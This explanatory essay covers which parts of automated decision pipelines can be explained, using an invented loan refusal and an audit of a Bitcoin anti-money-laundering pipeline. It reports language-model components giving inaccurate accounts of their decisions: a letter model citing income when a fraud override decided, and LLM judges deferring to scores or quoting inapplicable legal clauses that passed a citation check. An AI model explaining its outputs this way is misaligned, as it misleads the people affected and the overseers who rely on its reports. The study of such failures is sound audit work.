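# Which parts of an automated decision system cannot be explained to a human, and what to do about them

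## What is a decision pipeline, and what would it take to explain one of its parts?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or supplies information that officials and employees use to make them. Lenders, welfare offices, employers and hospitals use such systems to decide who gets a loan, a benefit, an interview or a treatment. Usually several models, some fixed rules and one or more staff handle a case in turn, each working from what came before. This chain, from the incoming case to the outcome, is a decision pipeline. A component is one part of the pipeline with its own input and output, such as a model, a rule, a database search or a human reviewer. The decision subject is the person the decision is about.

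People who want a decision explained tend to ask about "the algorithm", as though there were only one, because they usually cannot see how the decision was made. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* points out that a loan applicant often cannot tell whether a person, a hand-written rule, a trained model or some mixture of them made the decision. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) adds that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose the model was used for or in a bad assumption about how staff would use it.

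### A lender's pipeline

The lender described here is invented, but banks already run systems much like the parts of its pipeline. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that banks now let AI tools score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent at TD Bank that gathers missing documents and verifies the data in mortgage applications. ING also uses AI to speed up mortgage applications (*ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process*, Computer Weekly, 2026).

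The invented pipeline has six steps. The right-hand column follows one applicant, Nadia, through them.

| Component | Job | Result for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Extraction model, a language model | Extracts income and payment history from documents | $3,100 a month; one late payment in two years |
| (b) Default model, a boosted-tree model | Estimates the chance of default | 6% |
| (c) The 8% rule | Refuses if the estimate is above 8% | No refusal |
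| (d) Fraud override | Refuses if a fraud detector scores a linked account at 0.90 or more | Score of 0.93, so refusal |
| (e) Clerk | Reviews some refusals | No review |
| (f) Letter model, a language model | Writes the refusal letter | "Income too low for existing debts" |

Nadia has two part-time jobs. The extraction model picked up the payslips from one and missed $700 a month from the other. Using that lower income, the default model estimated her chance of default at 6%; with the correct income, it would have estimated 5%. Both figures were under the limit. But Nadia still shares a bank account with a former flatmate, and the fraud detector, a separate model of account activity, scored that account at 0.93. That score triggered an override, a rule that can set the outcome regardless of the other components' outputs, and her application was refused. The letter model then received her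 file, the word "refused" and an instruction to give a reason. It wrote a polite paragraph about her income, although the fraud score had caused the refusal.

The 6% is a prediction of how likely Nadia is to default, while the refusal is a decision by the lender that affects her. People at the lender chose the thresholds that turn predictions into decisions. Suppose the lender earns $4 on every $100 that borrowers repay and loses $46 on every $100 that goes into default. It then breaks even when the chance of default is 4/(4 + 46), or 8%. This calculation fully explains the 8% threshold without describing how the default model arrives at its estimates. Even a perfect account of the default model would not explain why Nadia was refused, because her estimate was below the 8% threshold.

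*Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a pipeline that flags suspicious cryptocurrency transactions, defines this structure formally. Each component computes its output from the outputs of earlier components, sometimes with an element of chance. A fixed decision function then maps all the outputs to a decision. Before any review, the lender's function returns "refuse" if the estimated chance of default, p, is above 0.08 or the fraud score, f, is at least 0.90. In the cryptocurrency pipeline, too, a language model writes the justification, but a fixed rule can settle the case alone, so the justification may come from a component that did not determine the decision.

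In many pipelines, a person makes the final decision, at least officially. The 118 firms surveyed for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI and fully autonomous decisions in only 2%. These figures are becoming dated, and the next survey was open for responses until the end of July 2026 (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026).

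Explaining one case is also different from explaining the system. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) uses the standard terms. A local explanation applies to a given case, and a global one gives an overview, for instance of the weight that yearly income carries across all applications. "Your shared account scored 0.93" is a local explanation, while "The override accounts for one refusal in thirty" would be a global one, and Nadia couldn't tell from it whether the override caused her refusal. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) relates its own scheme to one by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, which makes finer distinctions. In Creel's scheme, a person may know how the program works as a whole, how the code carries that out, or what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion. A lender could publish every rule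 it has and still be unable to reconstruct what ran on the day Nadia applied.

### Explained to whom, and for what?

Financial authorities have no agreed definition of explainability. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) collect several in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. US agencies define it as how an AI approach gets from inputs to outputs. The OECD wants people affected by an outcome to be able to understand how it came about. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Much of the disagreement arises because the authorities have different readers in mind for the explanation.

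Brännström and colleagues define transparency relative to a role, such as candidate, recruiter or auditor. On their account, a system is transparent to a role to the degree that its structure can be used to answer the questions someone in that role has reason to ask, given their rights and duties. They developed this definition using a recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adoption. They deliberately leave aside whether the recipient will understand the answer, reasoning that a true answer has to exist before anyone can phrase it well. That order seems right, though an applicant needs an answer that is both true and understandable.

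Nadia wants to know why the lender refused her and what she could change. Górski complains that consumers get either too little, such as a notice that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no link to their situation. Nadia can use a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the decision. The change must also be one she can make. Górski's example is an applicant whom a model marks down for age, who cannot become younger but might be able to cancel some credit cards. For Nadia, the useful explanation is about the shared account. The lender has a reason to hesitate to give it, because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, the explanations most useful to a rejected applicant are also the most useful to somebody trying to game the model.

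The clerk has to answer Nadia's phone call. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who work with AI systems, including five bankers and loan officers who use an automated underwriting system that approves or refuses their customers. One banker said of these customers: "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." These workers wanted an explanation they could pass on, covering which factors led to a refusal and what would change it. They also wanted to be able to record context. Two of them described bankruptcies that followed a medical event or a natural disaster, which the system gave them little means to take into account. Five people are a small sample, but their complaint is specific, and Nadia's clerk would share it, because the file on the screen shows only an estimate of 6%, a limit of 8% and a refusal.

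An auditor is more interested in everyone like Nadia than in Nadia herself. The auditor wants to know how often the override refuses people who turn out to be honest, whether its refusals fall more heavily on people who share accounts, and who those people are. The auditor also needs records good enough to reconstruct any one decision afterwards. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which works through a payment-fraud system, lists tamper-evident logs as the first requirement of compliance officers and regulators, while the analysts who review flagged payments want to see quickly which features raised the alarm.

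The engineer wants to find faults and would start with the missing payslip. *GFGE* (2026) lists data quality and model structure as typical things for a developer to inspect. A table of internal weights may be exactly what the engineer needs, but it would be useless to Nadia. Accountability, roughly the duty of an identifiable party to answer for a decision, depends on some of these people getting their answers, but the answers need not be the same.

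### Faithful and plausible explanations

Nadia's letter is well written but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the process that produced the output. One of its examples, similar to the lender's letter model, is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. Its output reads well but isn't guaranteed to match what the decision model did. Language models have a similar tendency when they explain their own outputs. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to training on human writing, which favours answers that sound like a person's.

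If Nadia believes the letter, she may take extra shifts for six months, apply again and get the same refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

Careful reading does not protect against this, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without matching the model. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to justify its answers, but picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the odd highlights would put them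 on guard, but none of the highlights would accurately explain how the system reached its answer.

If the lender's log records that the override fired and the 8% rule did not, anybody with access can still check the letter against the log in a minute. There is no comparable record, in plain terms, of how the default model reached 6%. Researchers have to use indirect tests to check explanations of what happens inside a model, and the results vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of case.

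### Models that a person can follow

How much a person can follow depends on what is inside the component, and four kinds of model matter for most pipelines.

A decision tree is a chart of questions about the input, such as "Is monthly income below $2,000?", in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. A learning algorithm uses past cases to choose the questions, at each point picking one that best separates, for example, borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted.

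A boosted ensemble is many small trees built one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its output is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. For a default model, the software converts this sum into a probability.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by different weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed curve to the total. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the billions, until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody assigns a meaning to any individual weight.

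A large language model is a very large neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it first on enormous amounts of writing, then on examples and ratings of good answers. The same model can then extract a figure from a payslip or draft a letter.

Boosted ensembles deserve particular attention because they are so common. The Bank of England found that gradient boosting, the usual method of building them, accounted for 32% of all reported uses, compared with 10% for the family of networks that includes language models.

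*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two ways of understanding a model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A decision tree of four plain questions is both. A weighted sum of 300 financial indicators can be decomposable, since each weight has a stated meaning, but nobody can hold all of it in mind, so it isn't simulatable. A tiny neural network with unlabelled inputs would be simulatable but not decomposable, because a patient person could do the arithmetic by hand without knowing what the inputs or calculations meant.

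The payment-fraud system in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* shows how far a boosted ensemble is from being simulatable. It has 87 inputs and 250 trees, each up to six comparisons deep, so one score takes up to 1,500 comparisons. At two seconds each, a person would need up to fifty minutes to work out the score of one payment, and the whole model can have 16,000 endpoints. Decomposing the model does not help much, because although each comparison is easy to read, the number at the end of a tree is a correction to what the other trees got wrong and means little on its own.

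Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. The parts of a decomposable model can also look more meaningful than they are. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

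The clerk is also a component, and passes neither test. As Lipton points out, people explain their decisions in words afterward without revealing anything about how their brains reached them.

### Three sources of opacity

A component is opaque to a person who cannot learn or cannot follow how it works. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and mathematical form of machine learning, which fit badly with how people reason. Burrell wrote mainly about models, but Cobbe and colleagues extend the list to whole decision processes. The lender's pipeline contains all three sources.

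The fraud override is unexplained because it is kept secret. The rule only compares two numbers, and Nadia could follow it at once if she knew of it. The lender keeps it quiet so as not to help fraudsters, and the supplier of the fraud detector may have trade secrets to protect. The remedy is to disclose the rule to Nadia or, where that would do harm, to an auditor in confidence. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system was a third party's intellectual property. Firms can also lack information about the systems they use. In the Bank of England's survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, against 34% that claimed complete understanding, and the main reason was models from outside suppliers. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a good deal of opacity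 in finance arises because suppliers hold information that firms lack, and that better contracts would reduce it.

The clerk struggles with the default model's documentation because they lack the technical skill to read it, though a statistician could read it easily. Training, plainer writing, or an expert who reads it for the clerk would help. For applicants, the expert seems better. Cobbe and colleagues object to making the public learn how models work when people have little choice about submitting to them.

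Because of the model's scale and form, even an engineer with every file and all the necessary training cannot say in a sentence why several hundred trees add up to 6%. The lender can replace the model with a simpler one, use a separate method to approximate what it does, or test its behaviour instead of trying to follow its workings.

A remedy for one source does little for another. Sending Nadia the full set of trees would end the secrecy around the default model, but she still would not understand it. A course in statistics would not reveal the 0.90 threshold. Explanation software for the default model, however good, would not explain her refusal, because that model did not refuse her. Removing one source can also expose another. If the supplier opened up its fraud detector, the lender might find that it contains a neural network, which would be hard to explain for a different reason.

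Cobbe and colleagues add another source, unwitting opacity, which arises when the people who build and run a system do not think to record what a later reviewer will need. It is the easiest source to prevent, but sometimes impossible to repair. Fraud scores change as accounts are used, so if the lender did not store the score of 0.93 on the day it refused Nadia, no disclosure, training or simpler model can recover it.

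## Which component made the decision?

Before explaining a component, a lender has to know whether that component decided the case. The explanation may come from a component that did not make the decision, as it did for Nadia, whose letter gave her income as the reason.

In her case, the lender's log shows which component made the decision. Other cases are harder because two rules may fire at once, one component may cancel another, or a language model may give different answers to the same file on different runs. For these cases, Chaughule and colleagues developed a procedure they call decision-source attribution. It requires a record of each component's output and the ability to re-run the pipeline with some of those outputs replaced.

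It also requires a list of the components, which an organisation may not have. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) represents a decision process as a network of sites, which hold information, and channels, which use it to produce new information. An eligibility check is a channel that takes an application and a set of criteria and produces a result. A channel can also be a person, and an assessor can break any channel down into a smaller network. The paper uses these diagrams to assess a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation, covering both the supplier's software and the employer's own hiring process. A diagram of the lender's pipeline would show that the letter model does not feed into the decision.

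### Replacing one output at a time

The auditor first picks an outcome to explain, such as "refused", and sets a neutral value for each component, which is the output the rest of the pipeline receives when that component is off. A rule that is off never fires, a language model that is off abstains, and a checking step that is off lets everything through. The auditor then replaces one component's recorded output with its neutral value, leaves the other recorded outputs unchanged, and recomputes the decision. If the outcome changes, the component was a but-for cause of it.

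Nadia gets the loan if the override is turned off, because her estimate of 6% is under the 8% limit. If the 8% rule is turned off instead, the override still refuses her, and blanking the letter doesn't change the decision. The override, counting the fraud detector as part of it, is therefore the only but-for cause of the refusal.

Now suppose her estimate had been 9%, so that both rules fired. Switching off either one leaves the other to refuse her, and the but-for test finds no cause at all. To handle this, Chaughule and colleagues use a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The auditor may first change some other components and then test whether the one in question makes a difference. The fewer changes this takes, the greater the component's share:

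degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other components the auditor has to change first. In Nadia's actual case, k is 0 for the override, so its responsibility is 1. If both rules fire, the auditor must switch off one before the other matters, so k is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. A component that makes no difference under any permitted change gets 0. To rule out invented causes, the definition also requires that the outcome stay the same while the component keeps its actual output, even if the auditor makes only some of the other changes.

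These fractions matter to an applicant. If both rules had fired but the letter had mentioned only the shared account, Nadia could have closed the account and been refused again under the other rule.

The procedure can still work when the log has some gaps. If a component's output is missing, Chaughule and colleagues calculate responsibility for every value consistent with the rest of the log and report the range of results.

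### Sharing out the credit

A single run does not show how often a component would behave the same way again, or how much it depends on other components. To address this, Chaughule and colleagues use Shapley values, which divide an outcome among contributors by averaging what each one adds across every order in which they could join. They treat whole components as the contributors, whereas lenders more often use Shapley values to divide a score among a model's inputs.

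Let v(S) be the probability of the outcome when the components in a set S run and all the others are at their neutral values. With n components, the credit of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

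Suppose a clerk reviews refusals like Nadia's and reverses half of them. The clerk alone never causes a refusal, the override alone always does, and together they produce one half the time. The override adds 1 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, so its credit is the average, 0.75. The clerk adds 0 if first and −0.5 if second, which averages −0.25. The credits sum to 0.5, the probability of refusal with both in place. The clerk's credit is negative because the clerk makes refusal less likely.

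The result depends on which neutral values the auditor chooses and how finely the auditor divides the pipeline. If the default model's neutral output were an average estimate of 9% instead of 0%, switching the model off would itself trigger a refusal, and a model that had correctly rated Nadia at 6% would get negative credit for refusals. Chaughule and colleagues therefore fix the neutral values in advance and state them with each result. When the 8% rule and the override both fire, each gets a credit of 1/2. If the auditor instead counts the default model and the 8% rule as two components, the override's credit rises to 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each, even though the pipeline is unchanged. Degrees of responsibility stay at 1/2 in this example, so they are safer to quote for a single case.

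The work also grows quickly. Three components have 8 possible subsets, and twenty have more than a million.

Engineers more often use ablation, in which they remove a component and measure how much accuracy falls. If the override refuses as many honest applicants as fraudsters, removing it would leave the lender's accuracy unchanged, and an engineer might conclude that it does nothing, although it decided every one of those cases. Ablation gives an average over many cases, so it cannot identify the cause of Nadia's refusal. It also cannot distinguish a reviewer who independently agrees with the override from one who copies the score that the override reads.

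### Direct and indirect effects of a score

To detect copying, the auditor has to separate the routes by which a score reaches the decision. Say the lender shows the fraud score to a clerk who has the power to refuse, and also feeds it to the override. Write Y(a, J(b)) for the outcome when the rules read score a and the reviewer, J, sees score b. If the score moves from s to s′, and E stands for the average over repeated runs, then

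direct effect = E[Y(s′, J(s))] − E[Y(s, J(s))]

indirect effect = E[Y(s, J(s′))] − E[Y(s, J(s))]

total effect = E[Y(s′, J(s′))] − E[Y(s, J(s))]

Suppose a score rises from 0.10 to 0.93, and a clerk refuses nobody at 0.10 but 30% of applicants at 0.93. The direct effect is 1, because the override refuses everyone at 0.93 whatever the clerk does. The indirect effect, through the clerk, is 0.3. The total effect is also 1, less than the sum of the two, because either the override or the clerk is enough to refuse an applicant. Chaughule and colleagues report all three figures for this reason.

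An auditor can measure how a score affects a reviewer's decision by showing the reviewer the same file again with a false score. This is simple when the reviewer is a language model, because it doesn't remember earlier runs. A clerk would remember the file, so the auditor would probably have to give matched files to different clerks and accept a less precise estimate.

### The audit of a Bitcoin pipeline

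Chaughule and colleagues applied the procedure to a pipeline that screens Bitcoin transactions for money laundering. One model scores each transaction for risk, and another scores the wallets linked to it. A language-model agent gathers evidence, and a second agent retrieves clauses from six regulatory documents. A language-model judge, normally the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, then gives a verdict with citations. A gate downgrades the verdict if the cited clauses do not support it. Finally, an override flags any transaction with a linked wallet that scores 0.90 or more, regardless of the judge's verdict.

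The 120 test cases included 80 lawful transactions and 40 with links to illicit wallets. Only 8 of those 40 were themselves illicit. The pipeline flagged a case with an average probability of 0.587. That probability divides among the three components as follows.

| Cases | Wallet override | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 lawful transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
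| 40 with links to illicit wallets | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The override gets about 94% of the credit. All of the judge's credit comes from flags on lawful transactions, which were false alarms. The gate's credit is negative because it cancelled most of them. Stored runs from an earlier stage of the project show the same pattern in individual cases. Among 70 flagged cases, the override was a but-for cause in all 70 and the judge in at most 6. An analyst who read only the judge's justifications would have seen no sign of this.

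Responsibility and Shapley credit sometimes disagree. In one variant, Chaughule and colleagues let the override clear flags as well as raise them. In eight instances, the gate had already cancelled every flag before the clearing rule could act. The rule's responsibility in the actual run was therefore zero, but its Shapley credit was −1/6 because the Shapley average includes hypothetical pipelines with no gate. A lender redesigning its pipeline would want the credit, but someone in Nadia's position needs to know what actually happened.

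#### Changing only the score

The judge might still have been using the evidence, with the override then replacing its verdict. To test this, Chaughule and colleagues turned off the gate and the override and gave the judge 76 files, each once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90, changing nothing else. With the pipeline's own prompt, all four models tested reversed their verdict on every one of the 24 real Bitcoin transactions among the files.

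That prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier derived from the score, so the models were partly following instructions. Under a neutral prompt that described the score as an uncertain estimate, the effect fell from 100 percentage points to 57 for Llama 8B but stayed at 100 for the larger Llama 70B. The models differed more on 28 invented money-laundering cases with readable facts. When those facts contradicted the score, Llama 8B gave the verdict that matched the score in 96% of calls under the pipeline's prompt, compared with 16% for Llama 70B.

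The type of evidence seems to explain much of this. The Bitcoin data are anonymous numbers, and Chaughule and colleagues accept that deferring to a fairly good detector is not irrational when no other evidence is readable. But a judge that defers adds only prose to the detector's finding. In the full pipeline, altering the score shown to the judge changed the final flag rate by only 0.037 for Llama 8B, because the gate rejected nearly all the judge's flags and the override decided the rest.

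#### Citations that do not apply

The judge's legal citations also didn't reliably show what had driven its decision. Chaughule and colleagues took the invented cases, hid the score, and replaced the relevant clauses with ones about a different kind of laundering. Llama 8B still flagged 90% of the violating cases, compared with 100% under the right clauses. In 50 of its 123 flags under the wrong clauses, it quoted one of those clauses word for word as its basis. Every such quotation passed the pipeline's citation check, which only confirmed that the words appeared in the retrieved text. One model, Qwen2.5 14B, responded to the clauses under the neutral prompt, with its flag rate falling from 99% with the right clauses to 41% with the wrong ones.

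#### A prompt cut short

A software setting nearly spoiled the audit. In the first runs, nobody had set how much text the judge could take in, so the server applied its own limit and cut off longer prompts without warning. When Chaughule and colleagues later compared settings on the 120 cases, the judge gave no verdict in 70% of them with a limit of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), but gave one in every case with a limit of 32,000.

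The override dominated in both conditions, but the short limit reduced the judge's credit to roughly zero and changed the gate's credit from negative to positive. An auditor who missed the truncation would have described the wrong pipeline. Any lender that uses a language model in its chain could make the same mistake, and can guard against it by logging the prompt the model actually received and counting missing verdicts.

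#### Hiding the score from the judge

Chaughule and colleagues also tried a "blind-first" design, which hides all scores from the judge and runs the wallet rule separately. Cases go to a person if the judge and the rule disagree or if the gate does not support a flag. Under this design, Llama 8B flagged all 120 cases, which suggests that it had relied on the score to distinguish between them. With Qwen2.5 14B, all 8 illicit transactions reached a person, compared with 45% of runs on those transactions under the old design. The share of runs on lawful transactions that reached a person also rose, from 57% to 73%.

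Even this judge was not fully blind to the score, because the agent that gathered its evidence had seen it. The score affected how the agent investigated, including how many wallet lookups it made. A simple classifier could tell high-scoring lawful transactions from low-scoring ones fairly well using only these traces (0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). A lender that wants an independent second opinion from its clerk would have to hide the fraud score from both the clerk and everyone who prepares the clerk's file.

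#### How far the results reach

We can know which component makes a decision without knowing whether it decides well. In the Bitcoin pipeline, the override produced every flag on a fresh set of cases. It flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 lawful ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The audit covers one pipeline in depth, and its main test included only 8 illicit transactions. Its judges were open models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger judge might receive a larger share of the credit, though the override could still flag cases without the judge. Some of the credits follow from the design alone. For example, if a judge never flags a case, an override that can act alone must receive all the credit, so Chaughule and colleagues do not count such results as findings.

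Smaller tests on two other published pipelines used a Llama 8B model in place of the original language models. In RiskTagger, a language model grades how suspicious a cryptocurrency address looks. Re-running identical inputs changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses but hardly ever changed the final label, because the released code turns every grade into the same label. That finding holds whichever model does the grading. In OCR-APT, which writes reports on suspected computer attacks, the language model described all 26 candidates as attacks, although 18 were harmless. A better model might well do better on this task.

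### Asking a language model to read the log

Giving the log to a language model and asking what went wrong takes less work than re-running the pipeline. Researchers have tested this mostly on multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected logs of failed runs from 127 such systems. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Language models that read the logs named the correct agent at most 53.5% of the time and the correct step at most 14.2% of the time. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, and going through it step by step worked best for naming the step.

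Later methods do better on the same logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error passes from step to step before identifying its source. On logs from a hand-built system, this method finds the correct agent 74.1% of the time and the correct step 32.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing the step at random. On logs from automatically assembled systems, it finds the agent 66.7% of the time and the step 50.0% of the time, compared with 19.1% for guessing the step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) pools the two sets and reaches 72.3% for agents and 52.7% for steps with the 2026 model GLM-5.2.

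Little of this gain has come from newer models alone. When Deng and colleagues simply showed three 2026 models the whole log, they found the exact step in 15% to 18% of cases. They came within one step of it in about 46%, so part of the difficulty may lie in which of two neighbouring steps the experts chose.

Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting a single error, so the true cause is known. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues identified the agent at fault up to 85.4% of the time and the step up to 80.3%, while whole-log prompting found about 70% of the steps. Cleaner labels probably explain some of the difference, but planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

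#### Why reading is not enough

An early mistake often looks harmless, even when it causes serious errors later. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover. A reader who scores each step separately tends to blame the recovery attempts. Similarly, in the lender's pipeline, a missing payslip would look harmless compared with the extreme default estimate it caused.

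Logs may also omit information needed to trace a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that at least 21% of the failures collected by Zhang and colleagues could not be reliably traced, because the logs recorded what agents wrote but not what they had received. On a new set of 220 failures with full records, the best method that only read the log identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. Removing the inputs and the system's description reduced these figures to 54% and 17%. With full records, letting the method re-run the system raised the figure for steps slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

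Chen and colleagues also assign blame by a different convention. If a later component was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they count the miss as the decisive step. Suppose a missing payslip led to a wrongful refusal even though a clerk had checked the file. Zhang and colleagues would blame the extraction model, while Chen and colleagues would blame the clerk. Evidence cannot settle which convention is right, so a lender has to choose one before it investigates.

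High scores for identifying the step that caused a failure can come from how the failures are labeled. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step, without using any of the text, is correct for 67% to 96% of the failures they examined. Most of the failures in their own test set were omissions, in which an agent gave up early, and by convention the label for an omission falls near the end. When they replayed 596 failures, only 11.1% had a step after which success was impossible.

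Strong models also disagree. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three judges from different model families chose the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. Judges based on GPT-6 also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. Asking a model why an application failed is therefore risky, because it may blame a component even when none was at fault.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished log cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. It proposes restoring the system to the point in question, changing one thing, and letting it continue. Some tools already do roughly this. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if replacing it and re-running everything after it turns failure into success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026)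 re-runs a step many times to see how the spread of outcomes shifts, and uses Shapley values where steps interact.

Re-running a decision can also mislead, because the restored system may differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. The saved copies were identical by the usual check and matched one another every time, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so comparing outcomes alone would have missed the problem. A lender can test for this by re-running some past cases unchanged and checking each component's output against the log before relying on any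 re-run in which something has been changed.

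## Which components cannot be explained to a human?

Once a lender knows which component decided a case, it still has to find out how fully a person can explain that component. A person can follow some components step by step from input to output. They can only summarise others, for example by listing the inputs that counted most, which leaves out part of the working. They can only test the rest, by changing the input and seeing what happens to the output. The components below run roughly from easiest to hardest to explain, although secrecy or a missing record can make any of them harder.

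### Rules, scorecards and small trees

Anyone can follow the 8% rule, because it compares two numbers and both are in the log. Explaining why the limit is 8% is harder, and requires a record of the $4 gain and $46 loss used in the lender's break-even calculation. A reviewer cannot recover those figures from the limit, since a gain of $2 and a loss of $23 also gives 8%, and the lender could instead have copied the limit from a competitor. The 0.90 in the fraud override may not come from any calculation.

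*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) lists what a reviewer should be able to find out about such a choice, including who set the requirement, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The answers matter because the cut-off also determines who bears the harm from mistakes. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) cites cases in welfare, probation and foster care where governments shifted the risk of error onto their most vulnerable citizens. If the lender lowered the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80, it would catch more fraudsters but also refuse more people like Nadia.

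A scorecard gives points for facts about the applicant and adds them up. If it has 12 lines, a clerk can work out the total in half a minute and see which lines hurt the applicant's score. A small decision tree is just as easy to follow. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) shows one that predicts household income from answers to a US survey, and four sentences explain every prediction it can make. Neither kind of model shows why a line is worth five points instead of three, or why a question splits applicants at $2,000. Those numbers usually come from past cases, so the reasons for them are in that data.

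### Boosted ensembles

The four-sentence tree accounted for only 28% of the variation in income on new data, while a boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, accounted for 55%. Liu and colleagues calculate that describing the ensemble in the same way would take 32,000 sentences. An ensemble of 1,000 such trees can have 64,000 leaves, the endpoints that hold the trees' possible outputs. Working out one estimate by hand would take up to 6,000 comparisons, against 1,500 for the payment-fraud model.

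Interactions between inputs also make the model harder to explain. An engineer can find the effect of Nadia's missing $700 by running the default model twice, which gives 6% and 5%. But no single rule about income produces that difference. Income may appear in hundreds of the trees, and its effect in each depends on earlier answers about debts or late payments. For another applicant, the same $700 might change the estimate by three points or not at all.

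Summaries can be quite good. Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules from their 500 trees, few enough for a person to read, and these accounted for 50% of the variation. But the rules form a different model, and for some applicants they would give a different estimate from the one the lender used. Methods that divide a single score among its inputs also leave out most of the calculation.

### Neural networks and language models

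Many systems first convert a document, an image or an account history into a list of several hundred numbers, which engineers call an embedding or a learned representation. Training adjusts the conversion until it helps with some task, and similar items usually get similar lists. Nobody decides what the 212th number stands for, and it may not match any idea people have a word for. An auditor can see which other accounts have lists close to one customer's, or alter that customer's account history and watch the list change.

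Even a simple model is hard to explain if its inputs are numbers with no known meaning. Suppose the fraud detector just multiplied 300 such numbers by fixed weights and added up the results. Anyone could check the sum and see that number 212 had raised Nadia's score, but they wouldn't know what number 212 represented.

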